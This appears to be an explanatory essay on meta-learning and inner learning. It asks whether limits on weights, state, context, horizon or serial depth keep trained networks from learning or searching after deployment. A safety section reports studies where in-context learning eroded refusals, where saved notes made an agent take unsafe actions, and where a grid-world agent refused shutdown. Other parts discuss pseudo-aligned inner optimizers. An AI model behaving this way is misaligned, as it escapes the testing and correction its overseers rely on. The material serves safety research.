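# Limiting network capacity, memory and horizon to keep trained models from learning to learn

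## What it means for a trained network to learn on its own

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. A neural network computes its outputs using weights, numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed once the network is in use. Some networks still get better at a task during use, with every weight frozen, and this improvement is called inner learning. It happens through activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs, or through notes that the network writes and later reads back. Meta-training, which can produce inner learning, trains one network on many tasks so that it does well on each within a single run, without weight changes during the run.

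The best-known case is in-context learning, where a large language model reads a few worked examples in its input and handles the next one better. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the only part of a deployed language model that adapts, and compares such models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow the present moment but form no new long-term memories. An agent can work around this limitation by saving notes on what it learns and reading them back into its input later.

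### The outer loop and the inner loop

One of the simplest examples is an agent choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a network two such machines. For each episode, they drew two payout probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and held them fixed for 100 pulls. Before every pull, the network received its last choice, the reward from that choice and the number of the pull, but it was not told which machine was better.

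Two processes ran at different speeds. In the outer loop, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to raise the total reward. In the inner loop, within one episode, the weights stayed fixed and only the network's hidden state changed. The new state *h*ₜ is a function of the old state *h*ₜ₋₁, the last choice, the last reward and the time *t*, and the next choice depends on *h*ₜ. The weights determine this function, so only the outer loop alters it. The researchers cleared *h* at the start of each episode.

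Wang and colleagues then set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. They measured cumulative regret, the sum over all pulls of the gap between the better machine's average payout and that of the machine the network chose. The frozen network had lower regret than two standard hand-written algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, and higher regret than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. These figures average the five best of 100 training configurations, so they show the method's potential rather than its typical performance. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

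Training the weights produces a second learner because the payouts change with every episode. No fixed choice of machine does well on average, so the outer loop can raise the score only by finding weights that make the network use the early pulls to guide the later ones. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built the same pressure into their objective. They let an agent play several episodes in one unchanging environment, kept its hidden state from episode to episode, and trained it on the total reward across the series.

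With 50 machines and 500 pulls, their network earned 438.9 on average after reinforcement learning, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network therefore had enough capacity for a better procedure, but reinforcement learning had not produced it. So a weak inner learner does not prove that a network is too small for a strong one.

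### What meta-training can produce, and how to tell

Meta-training may not produce a network that can learn on its own. Suppose each pair of slot machines had a visible serial number and training used only fifty pairs. The weights could then store which machine is better for each number, and the network would choose well from its first pull. This is task memorization, in which a network performs well immediately on tasks seen in training but does not improve with examples or succeed on new tasks.

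Now suppose the pairs have no serial numbers and each is one of two kinds, either 90% on the left and 10% on the right or the reverse. After a pull or two, the network can tell which kind it faces, and it applies the stored answer. This process, called task identification, looks like learning, and within the training tasks the network's performance does improve with experience.

A fixed heuristic is a rule that works passably on many tasks but does not build on experience. One example is "stay after a payout, switch after a miss", applied to two slot machines that pay out 80% and 30% of the time. It picks the better machine on 50% of first pulls, 75% of second pulls and about 78% from the third onward. A general learning procedure, by contrast, keeps accumulating evidence, even on tasks unlike any in training.

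*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for these differences. In the paper, a function that maps labelled examples and a query to an answer counts as a learning algorithm only if its answers improve with more examples. The researchers made each task by scrambling images with a random linear projection and shuffling the labels. They then showed a frozen network a sequence of examples and measured the change in its accuracy from the first to the last. They did this for a task from training, a new scrambling, and a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing after training on handwritten digits. As the number of training tasks increased, the same kind of network went from memorization to identification to general learning.

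| Result of meta-training | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | Good at once, no gain | Poor, no gain | Poor, no gain |
| Task identification | Gain with examples | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Fixed heuristic | Passable, soon flat | Passable, soon flat | Flat, at whatever level the rule reaches |
| General learning procedure | Gain with examples | Gain with examples | Gain with examples |

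The stay-or-switch rule gains 28 points between the first pull and the last, nearly all of them on the second pull, which shows why the whole curve matters and not just its two ends.

Real networks can also fall between these categories. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of slot machines whose payout probabilities always summed to one. Agents trained only on payout probabilities of 10% and 90% also did well on such pairs with probabilities anywhere between 0 and 100%, so they were doing more than looking up one of two stored answers. But when the two machines' probabilities were unrelated, these agents did worse than agents trained on unrelated pairs. They had a learning procedure, but it relied on the probabilities summing to one, as they had in training.

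The training objective doesn't settle which row a network ends in either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that with a finite set of training tasks, the best possible solution is task identification, which means treating every new input as one of those tasks, or as a weighted mixture if several fit. But in a linear-regression version with 16 training tasks, the models first learned the average task, then reached a solution that carried over to unseen tasks, and only then memorized the training set. A network whose training is stopped partway may therefore generalize better than one trained to the end.

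The test also works on language models if they cannot have memorized the task. *MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of mathematics and gave models worked examples of the new rules. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, scored 17.4% with no examples and 19.4% with either eight or 64.

Improvement over repeated attempts doesn't prove that a model is learning from its rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed language models their own earlier attempts at a task, each with its score. The models improved from attempt to attempt, but they improved almost as much when the scores were inverted, and about as much when the scores were randomized or deleted. With a fixed set of earlier attempts, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem had gains that depended on correct scores. Much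 of the effect looks like imitation. Showing Qwen-3.5-9B earlier programs raised the share of its outputs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. It is therefore useful to test models with the feedback removed, as well as with examples added. Most of these language models fail that test, unlike the slot-machine network, whose performance fell to chance without rewards.

### Five quantities that a designer can limit

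Parameters are the network's weights, and their number sets how much it can store in training. State is the information about the current run that the network can use for its next prediction. People often call both "size", but they can differ by orders of magnitude. The slot-machine network had 48 recurrent units, which gave it roughly ten thousand weights, but everything it had learned about the two machines had to fit into the fewer than a hundred numbers it carried from one pull to the next.

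A recurrent network compresses each new input into a state of constant size, then discards the input. An attention network, the type behind most language models, keeps a record of every earlier input in its context window and uses those records for each prediction. Kirsch and colleagues describe the size of an attention network's state as proportional to the number of layers, times the size of the vectors stored at each layer, times the length of the sequence. Twelve layers, vectors of 64 numbers and a thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) give a state on the order of 768,000 numbers.

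The third quantity, context length, is how much past input a model can attend to at once. In an attention network, doubling the context length doubles the state without changing the layers. With a context of one token, the network could not learn from a run at all, just as a recurrent network could not if someone wiped its state at every step.

Horizon is the number of steps over which an agent can gather and use information, or over which training credits its actions. It is a property of the task rather than the network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) includes it in the formal definition of a task, along with the loss and the rules for how one observation follows another. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows its effect. Of eleven machines, one pays 5, nine pay 1, and the last pays between 0.1 and 1 in an amount that reveals which machine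 pays 5. Given five pulls, their trained agent used the first pull on the informative machine and then got 5 on each of the other four. With only one pull, the same network with the same memory would do better not to seek information, because the informative machine pays 0.55 on average and a random pick among the others pays 1.4.

Serial depth is the number of computations that must happen one after another to produce an output. An attention network processes its input tokens in parallel, so its serial depth for one prediction depends on the number of layers, not the length of the input. A recurrent network processes its inputs in order, so its hundredth output comes at the end of a chain of a hundred steps. An attention network can lengthen its own chain by generating intermediate text and using it as input.

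### Unchecked behaviour, and learning without search

Inner learning is a safety concern because developers test a model as it leaves training, and inner learning changes its behaviour afterwards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of software repairs, with no change to its weights. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied notes from trivial coding chores in which a user had asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to stop seeking confirmation. The notes raised the model's rate of unsafe actions on simulated high-stakes tasks from below 1% to between 66% and 81%. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared agents that rewrite their own instructions with paired agents that cannot, and found safety failures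 only in the former. Their method searched for such cases, so it does not show how common they are. Behaviour acquired in this way could also work against correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, and describes a simple grid world in which the best-scoring behaviour is to refuse shutdown requests. An agent could discover such a strategy during use, after the last test, but this risk is inferred, whereas the loss of caution has been measured.

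A network can learn on its own without being a mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which also proposes conditions that might encourage or discourage such systems. Learning and searching can each occur without the other. A network choosing between two slot machines could learn by storing a single number, its leaning towards the left machine, and adjusting it after every payout, without comparing any plans. Another network could plan each move in a game by searching a tree of predicted positions, without carrying anything over to the next game.

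Researchers have disagreed over how much the slot-machine results reveal about search. In a 2020 discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Rohin Shah argued that they reveal almost nothing, because any good policy for this problem must depend on past rewards, so basic theory already predicts improvement under frozen weights. Another participant pointed to a further experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the network's choices resembled look-ahead planning, though Wang and colleagues allow other interpretations of that pattern. Shah's argument is the stronger one, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. Accuracy curves can therefore show that a network has learned to learn without showing that it searches internally. Whether or not it does, a safety guarantee that rests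 on what a system cannot do fails once the system can acquire new abilities during use, as the commenter Vaniver pointed out.

Limiting a network's state or context might prevent inner learning, and a short horizon might remove the incentive for it. Limiting parameters could backfire, because training may be more likely to make a network work out answers when it has too little room to store them. Which of these limits stop inner learning, and could anyone rely on them to keep a deployed system the same as the one its developers tested?

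## The 2019 hypotheses about which limits discourage inner optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues published the first systematic list of such limits in 2019, though it concerned search rather than learning. They asked what makes training more or less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, and discussed six features: how easily training can reach a search algorithm, the network's capacity, a bias towards simplicity, a penalty on computing time, the ability to save and recall information, and search built in by the designers. Their arguments were theoretical. They ran no experiments because they expected inner optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and saw no good way to tell whether a given network was one. Several of their hypotheses are relevant to inner learning too, since a network that learns during use also needs somewhere to keep what it has learned.

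### Why varied tasks favour search

Training can store good behaviour in a network as heuristics, or it can produce a network that works out what to do while it runs. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. In chess, a stored heuristic has to work in an enormous number of positions, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one. The advantage of search should therefore grow with the variety of situations a network encounters.

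Hubinger and colleagues put this argument into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so ten bits single out about one policy in a thousand. Suppose an environment has *N* situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The trained network supplies *x* more bits in whichever situation it faces, and producing a network that can do this uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits. Training has to spread the remainder over all *N* situations, but the network can spend its *x* bits on one. The model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that gives the highest total per situation:

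x* = argmax [(P − f(x)) / N + x], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

The paper doesn't specify *f*. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000, the best *x* is *N*/2, up to a maximum of 100, at which point producing the search uses the whole training budget.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Total bits without inner search | Total bits with best x | Total bits with x capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 1,002.5 |
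| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 | 104.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | about 15 |

With ten situations, inner search adds 0.25% to the total, and the cap doesn't reduce that total. When there are a thousand, the entire total comes from inner search, and the cap removes 85% of it. Under these assumptions, a designer can limit search with little loss only where search added little.

A penalty on search works differently from a cap. If each bit of inner search lowers the training score by half a bit, the best *x* falls from 5 to 2.5 with ten situations. With a thousand situations it stays at 100, because search still helps more than anything training could store in advance. A mild penalty therefore doesn't reduce search in the setting where search is strongest.

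The model also leaves out reachability, which is whether training can find a given algorithm. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each of which must at least approximately improve the score. It can reach a search algorithm only through a series of such improvements, and much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. For example, a network that can list possible moves but can't predict their results gains nothing from the list.

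One rough way to represent this obstacle is to assume that any inner search uses an extra 500 training bits. Search then has no net benefit until there are 45 situations, at which point the best *x* jumps from zero to 22.5. With *x* capped at 5, search has no net benefit until there are more than 105 situations. So when search takes many bits to start, a cap on its power can also remove the incentive to develop it.

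Readers questioned the model's assumptions when this part of the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). One assumption is that the cost *f*(*x*) does not depend on *N*, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. One commenter called this "blatantly false", because practical search relies on knowledge of its domain. For instance, finding the longest path through a set of linked points is hard in general but easy if the links never lead back to an earlier point. A co-author replied that the cost only has to be roughly independent of the environment, and that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The commenter strongly held the opposite view, and neither offered evidence.

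Another commenter doubted that every situation needs its own policy. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text, so extra tasks can raise the return on training instead of diluting it. This objection is the more damaging one because if a thousand tasks can share ten policies, *N* is effectively 10, and the best *x* in the worked example drops from 100 to 5. But the shared policy might work out each new task from its context, so the objection weakens the case for inner search without ruling out inner learning.

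The model also assumes that a bit from training and a bit from the running network are interchangeable, and that training finds the best split between them, though gradient descent has no direct way to do that. The exact numbers therefore matter less than the direction of the effect. That direction led Hubinger and colleagues to suggest restricting the tasks a system trains on, for example by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system. They also suspected that tasks involving people carry extra risk, because people often optimize and a network that learns to predict them might reuse the same machinery for a search of its own.

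### Small networks and compressed policies

Limiting model capacity can make inner search either less or more likely. Hubinger and colleagues use "model capacity" to mean the range of algorithms that training can find, and a narrower range is less likely to include search. But a size limit also pushes training to get as much performance as possible from the available space, which favours compressed policies. Search is one of these, because the network stores a way to find answers instead of the answers themselves.

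The 2019 paper gives the example of a network that has to output a path through one long maze. Suppose the route has 10,000 junctions with two exits each, so a list of turns takes 10,000 bits, while a general search procedure for finding paths takes 3,000. A network with room for 20,000 bits could hold either the list or the procedure. With room for 5,000 it could hold only the procedure, which would also solve new mazes, and with room for 2,000 it could hold neither. Tightening the limit would therefore push training towards search before making search impossible. The paper offers no way to tell at what capacity either effect would begin in a real network.

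A path-finder also needs space to record where it has been as it runs, and that space is state rather than weights. The forum version used the term "algorithmic range" instead of "model capacity", and a commenter pointed out that the two can differ. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input has high capacity but a very narrow range of algorithms. One of the authors replied that the two were basically the same, and changed the term in the paper to avoid confusing machine learning researchers.

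The commenter's distinction is worth keeping. The paper says that a table of this kind can never be an inner optimizer. Its examples of architectures more likely to produce one are recurrent networks and neural Turing machines (networks with a separate memory that they can read and write), which stand out for what they can compute during a run rather than for how many weights they have. Separating the two limits resolves much of the tension. Reducing the number of weights rewards compression, at least until there are too few to implement search, while reducing state or computing steps removes what search needs to run.

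Compression pressure can also come from penalizing large weights, making parts of a network share weights, or leaving out connections, and networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without these measures. Hubinger and colleagues add that evolution put strong compression pressure on the brain because it could shape the brain only through DNA. Deep learning adjusts the weights directly, so it has no such bottleneck. They predict that the more training favours simple solutions, the more it will favour search, so a designer who simplifies a network for safety could get the opposite result.

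There are two reasons to doubt that this pressure is strong. Search is short to write down because it repeats one cycle many times, but a network that passes its input once through a stack of layers has to store each cycle separately unless the layers share weights. Searching therefore saves such a network much less storage than it would save a computer program. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) also argues that when a network has a fixed computing budget, search uses computation that a better policy could use for something else. Both objections apply less to inner learning, which can be as simple as adjusting one stored number after each reward. Later experiments have directly tested whether small weight storage encourages inner learning.

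### Less time, but worse goals

An inner optimizer has to search while the network runs, which takes time. A penalty on that time should lead training to do more of the work in advance and store the results as heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected time penalties to discourage inner optimizers and penalties on description length to encourage them. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer.

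A time limit is weaker if the network can save information between outputs. A network that has to finish every computation before it produces an output has an implicit limit on how long it can search, but one that carries partial results forward can continue at the next step. With ten sequential operations per output, for example, it could spread a calculation of 1,000 operations over 100 outputs. This is why the paper lists statefulness as favouring inner optimizers, and it means that a limit on computation per output is only as strong as the limit on state. The most extreme case in the paper is a network that stores information from one episode to the next, a design it called "completely hypothetical" in 2019. Agents now do something similar with saved notes.

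Even a time penalty that works has a drawback, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it a "double-edged sword". The penalty may lead training to favor a pseudo-aligned inner optimizer, whose own objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in other situations, even if it produces somewhat worse results. Such an optimizer can run faster because it can pursue a convenient proxy without working out how each action serves the training objective. The paper compares this to evolution, which selects for reproduction but gave people a dislike of pain. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chances of reproducing twenty years later.

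The effect of a time penalty on the overall risk therefore depends on how much it changes both the chance of an inner optimizer and the chance that any such optimizer has the wrong objective. For example, if it halves the first from 20% to 10% but doubles the second from 30% to 60%, the chance of ending up with a misaligned optimizer stays at 6%. No one has measured either probability, so the paper gives a reason for caution about time penalties but can't show whether they help on balance.

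Limits on capacity involve a similar trade-off. A small network may be less likely to contain a search algorithm, but if it does, it may be too small to also represent the training objective accurately. Hubinger and colleagues call large capacity "both a blessing and a curse" for this reason. A preference for short descriptions looks worse on both counts. It favours search, and when the right objective is complicated, it favours a wrong one, because there are many wrong objectives and some will be easier to describe.

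Hard-coded optimization is the one measure on the list that might help with both problems. If designers supply the search themselves, such as the tree search in a chess program, the network is less likely to develop its own. A reader of the forum version asked how this would help if the danger is a misaligned objective, and Hubinger and colleagues answered that this part of their argument was only about whether inner optimization arises. Elsewhere in the paper, they say designers could influence the objective directly by training a separate model to predict the reward and having the built-in search use it. The predicted reward could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Hard-coding also isn't a limit on the system, since it builds search in by design.

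### Could heuristics be enough?

The hypotheses matter less if training rarely favours inner search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A commenter on the forum version disagreed, expecting that a big enough network with enough training could play well using a very large collection of heuristics. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, offered a partial test. One co-author thought the network played at about International Master level without the tree search, which is very good but not superhuman, and suspected that it already did some search internally. Hubinger and colleagues added a footnote restricting their claim to reasonable amounts of computation.

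The commenter also predicted that if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way would stop doing so. If so, shrinking a network would encourage inner search, which is the opposite of the usual expectation. The compression argument leads to the same conclusion for a different reason.

Another commenter described a game that heuristics can't handle. Players take turns adding a letter to a string. After ten turns, a cryptographic function scrambles the string, and a single bit of the result decides the winner, so a player has to try out possible sequences. The first commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic". When someone suggested machine learning as a realistic task that needs search, the first commenter replied that people and meta-trained networks both learn reasonably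 well without it, depending on how loosely one defines search. If so, a limit could prevent search without preventing inner learning.

The same commenter argued that search carries over to new situations only if the system knows its options, what each would lead to and how good those results would be. AlphaZero has the rules of its games, so it can simulate every move exactly. For the video games Dota and StarCraft, training appeared to do most of the optimization instead, although the trained networks might have searched internally without anyone noticing. The author replied that the difference is one of degree, because heuristics can do well in varied environments, some search does better, and more search does better still. Both can be right, since extra search helps only as far as a network can predict the results of its actions. The toy model omits this limit and counts every bit of search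 at full value, however poorly the network understands its environment.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger still expected training to produce search, because search generalizes well and is relatively simple. He also explained why good behaviour in training can't show whether a network searches. If a network is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, it will behave the same whether it seeks the exit or the arrow, until someone moves the arrow. Likewise, a network that searches and one that follows heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and differ only afterwards. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well.

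This argument explains how a limit on size, time or memory could matter even when it doesn't change training performance. It also means that a designer who tightened such a limit couldn't use the network's scores to confirm that it had stopped performing search. Tests with frozen weights, however, can show whether inner learning has stopped.

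## State size: attention and recurrent networks compared

In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues trained attention networks and recurrent networks on the same kind of image tasks, then froze the weights and measured how well each network learned from examples. The amount of state a network carried from one input to the next predicted its success much better than its number of weights did. If that holds generally, a designer could leave a network as large as its job requires and limit only its state.

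### From storing tasks to learning them

These were the scrambled-image tasks described earlier, built from datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each task *k* multiplied every image *x* by a random matrix *A*⁽ᵏ⁾ and replaced every label *y* with ρ⁽ᵏ⁾(*y*), where ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ is a random reordering of the ten labels. The matrix mixes all the pixels together, but two similar sevens remain similar. The correct label for a seven might be 2 in one task and 9 in the next. A single dataset could supply 2²⁵ tasks this way, or about 34 million.

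The network received 100 examples in a row. At each position it got a new image and the correct label of the previous one, and had to label the new image. Training minimized the total error over the sequence:

J(θ) = E_D [ Σⱼ l( f_θ(D₁:ⱼ₋₁, xⱼ), yⱼ ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, *D* for a randomly drawn task, D₁:ⱼ₋₁ for the labelled examples so far, and *l* for a penalty that grows as the network's probability for the correct label falls. The weights can store all the answers when there are few tasks, but with millions of tasks this becomes impractical and the network has to use the earlier examples.

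For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary feedforward network on one image at a time, with no earlier examples. It could only memorize tasks, and the number it could memorize grew in proportion to its size. The Transformer, the standard attention network, did well on an apparently unlimited number of new scramblings once it was large enough and had at least 8,192 (2¹³) training tasks. The change from memorizing or identifying tasks to learning new ones was abrupt. When one small Transformer was trained on around 6,000 tasks, almost all runs either memorized or generalized, though they differed only in their random seed.

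General learning could also take a long time to appear. With 65,536 tasks made from pictures of clothing, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 training steps and then fell sharply. During this plateau, the network picked up small biases in the training data and got slightly worse on unseen tasks. Adding tasks lengthened the plateau, and larger batches shortened it. The plateau disappeared when part of every batch used the same label order, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. A developer who stopped the original run at 30,000 steps would have found no general inner learning, even though the network would have developed it with more training.

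### The same number of weights, 400 times the state

Kirsch and colleagues then compared how accurately several methods could classify a 100th example after learning from 99 labelled ones. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. One of the methods was the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps.

| Method | How it uses the examples | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSML | Many small LSTMs that share weights | 79.0% | 68.5% |
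| Transformer | Attention, with fixed weights | 73.7% | 62.2% |
| Gradient descent | Changes the weights after each example | 70.3% | 50.8% |
| MAML | The same, from a meta-trained starting point | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| LSTM | One recurrent network, with fixed weights | 25.4% | 28.1% |

A recurrent network's state grows in proportion to its hidden size, which was 256 for this LSTM. In a Transformer, each attention layer stores a key and a value for every input. It uses the key to find the input again and then reads out the value. The default Transformer had a key size of 32, four layers and sequences of 100 examples. The earlier formula for an attention network's state therefore gives 32 × 4 × 100 = 12,800, which is 50 times the LSTM's hidden size.

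The constant factors left out of the formulas widen the gap. Each Transformer layer had eight attention heads, each with its own keys and values, so the full state contained 12,800 × 8 × 2 = 204,800 numbers. An LSTM carries two vectors of its hidden size, 512 numbers in total, so the Transformer's state was 400 times as large. By a rough count from the published settings, each network had between three and four million weights.

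The researchers trained several architectures at a range of state sizes to separate the effect of state size from other differences. One was a modified LSTM that stores a matrix instead of a vector, so its state grows with the square of its width. Networks with similar amounts of state learned about equally well even when they had very different numbers of weights.

The table also shows that a recurrent network can learn well, since VSML, which consists entirely of LSTMs, ranked first. The LSTMs share weights but each keeps its own state, so the total state can grow without adding weights. Sharing weights also makes VSML unaffected by the order of pixels and labels. This suits these tasks particularly well, so its result isn't due to state alone.

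The plain LSTM's poor result is harder to interpret. Kirsch and colleagues reported that LSTMs with larger hidden sizes "were harder to optimize", so 25.4% may reflect a failure of training as much as a shortage of memory. There is some reason to think memory was tight. The best version of gradient descent in the table was a linear classifier, which needs about 30,000 weights for these images of 3,072 numbers each. The LSTM had only 512 numbers to hold what it learned. But images of digits are highly compressible, so this comparison doesn't prove that 512 numbers were too few.

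### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

For some tasks, we can prove that a model's state is too small. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) considered any model that reads its input one token at a time and keeps only a state of fixed size. The model reads *n* random tokens from a vocabulary of *V* and then must repeat them. When it starts repeating, the only information it has about the string is in its state, so two strings that lead to the same state must produce the same output. A model with *S* possible states can therefore copy at most *S* of the *V*ⁿ possible strings correctly.

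To copy every string of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, a model needs at least *n* log₂ *V* bits of state. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so 1,000 tokens need about 15,600 bits, or 488 numbers of 32 bits each. Each missing bit halves the maximum number of strings the model can copy, so with ten bits too few it can copy at most one string in 1,024. This bound holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation, so neither can make up for missing state.

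A Transformer isn't subject to this limit because its state grows with its input. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a Transformer with two layers can copy a string. It finds the previous place where the last few tokens appeared and outputs the token that followed them there. The width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

Learning usually takes much less memory than copying. In the two-machine problem from Wang and colleagues, the best strategy depends only on how many times each machine has paid out and how many times it hasn't. After 100 pulls, those four counts have 176,851 possible combinations, so 18 bits are enough to store them. A state that small could not copy two tokens from the vocabulary above, but it could support optimal learning in that problem. This is the main weakness of a cap on state as a safety measure. For example, a user's wish not to be asked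 for confirmation, as in the notes that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less cautious, could be stored in a single bit.

A cap is more effective against learning that involves many separate facts. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how much state such facts require in Mamba, the best-known state-space model. State-space models are recurrent networks with a simplified update that allows fast training. They gave the model pairs of keys and values and later asked for the value of a given key. They found that Mamba compresses the keys into short codes that barely overlap and adds all the pairs together in one matrix. Looking up a key returns its value along with a little interference from every other pair.

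The state needed for reliable recall grows in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the state, as does increasing the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million. Koren and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no better coding scheme could change this relationship. They derived the exact formulas for a simplified Mamba and had to adjust a constant to fit the full model. A designer could use such a formula to estimate how many facts a model can keep, but not how much a single fact might change its behaviour.

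### Lack of room or failure of training?

Recurrent models often fail long before the information they must remember exceeds what their state can hold. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. A 300-letter string contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits, and the state of a Mamba model this size has at least a thousand numbers in every layer. Even so, the best recurrent model needed 100 times as many training examples as the Transformers, and the LSTM never learned to copy strings of this length.

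Fully trained language models showed a similar gap. A Transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion at retrieving one number from a phone book of at least 70 entries. When the researchers shuffled the words of ordinary text, which makes it harder to compress, the largest Mamba could not copy any 300-token passage correctly. In practice, then, Mamba's copying depends on how compressible the text is, even when its state has enough bits in principle.

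In another test, the recurrent models had to find a short sequence in a string and report what followed it. When they received the sequence after the string, they failed on strings longer than those in training. When they received it first, they could ignore everything that didn't match, and they handled longer strings perfectly. A small state is thus less of an obstacle when the input shows in advance which information will be needed.

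Poor tuning caused some of the failures. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) repeated the recall and copying experiments in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, using more than 3,000 runs and finer adjustments of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most of them and almost perfectly within a narrow range, which earlier comparisons could have missed.

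The shape of the network made just as much difference. A Mamba with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 copied none of the strings. Of two larger Mambas with 150 million parameters each, the one with 24 layers of width 1,024 copied 16% of the strings, and the one with 12 layers of width 1,408 copied all of them. If each unit of width carries the same amount of state, the deeper network had about 45% more total state than the wider one, so the counting limit can't explain why it did worse. These experiments used artificial tasks, but they show that a recurrent network's poor performance is weak evidence that its state is too small.

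*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) identified one cause of such failures. Mamba and similar models multiply their state by a decay factor at each step, so older inputs gradually fade. The researchers gave models a fixed dictionary of keys and values but altered 10% of the value tokens whenever an entry appeared in the input. A model that answered from associations stored in its weights, known as in-weights learning, would get 0.9⁸, or 43%, of eight-token values exactly right, while one that read the altered values from the input would get all of them right.

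Models that started training with weak decay reached perfect accuracy. Those that started with strong decay stayed at 43% throughout training, even though their state was large enough to do better. They stayed there because stored associations are available at full strength from the start, while information from the input has faded by the time the model needs it.

The paper's theory, which covers a simplified model with two possible labels, gives a threshold for this effect. Let α be the fraction of an example's signal that remains when the question arrives, *P* the number of items in the dictionary and ε the chance that a label is flipped. Training first favours memorization if α is below roughly √((1 − 2ε)/P). With 100 items and a 10% chance of flipping, the threshold is about 0.09. If the state keeps 95% of its contents at each step, an example from 20 steps back retains 36% of its signal,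 so training favours reading it from the input, while one from 100 steps back retains 0.6%, so training favours memorization.

Strong decay could therefore discourage inner learning without reducing the state. According to the theory, however, the model still learns to read its input after a delay roughly proportional to 1/α, so a longer training run could undo the protection. Decay also makes the model less reliable at following its input. Tong and colleagues adjusted the decay in Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters before training them to call software tools, and the models with stronger decay more often called tools that were not on the list they had received.

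### Inner learning without attention

A recurrent model can learn better than an attention model when the task is to maintain a running estimate. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied models that had to predict each new value in a noisy linear relationship from the earlier ones. They totaled how far the predictions fell short of the best possible ones across the whole sequence. In the simplest one-layer versions, the recurrent model did better by at least 15%. It gives older evidence gradually less weight, while this basic form of attention weights everything in its window equally, which makes its estimates either too cautious at the start or too noisy later.

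Full-sized designs showed the same advantage in memory use. In one experiment, networks had to predict rewards that depended on 30 hidden quantities, with each outcome arriving 16 steps late. Scores ranged from 0, for ignoring the past, to 1, for the best possible predictions. The smallest Transformer to score above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba) to do so.

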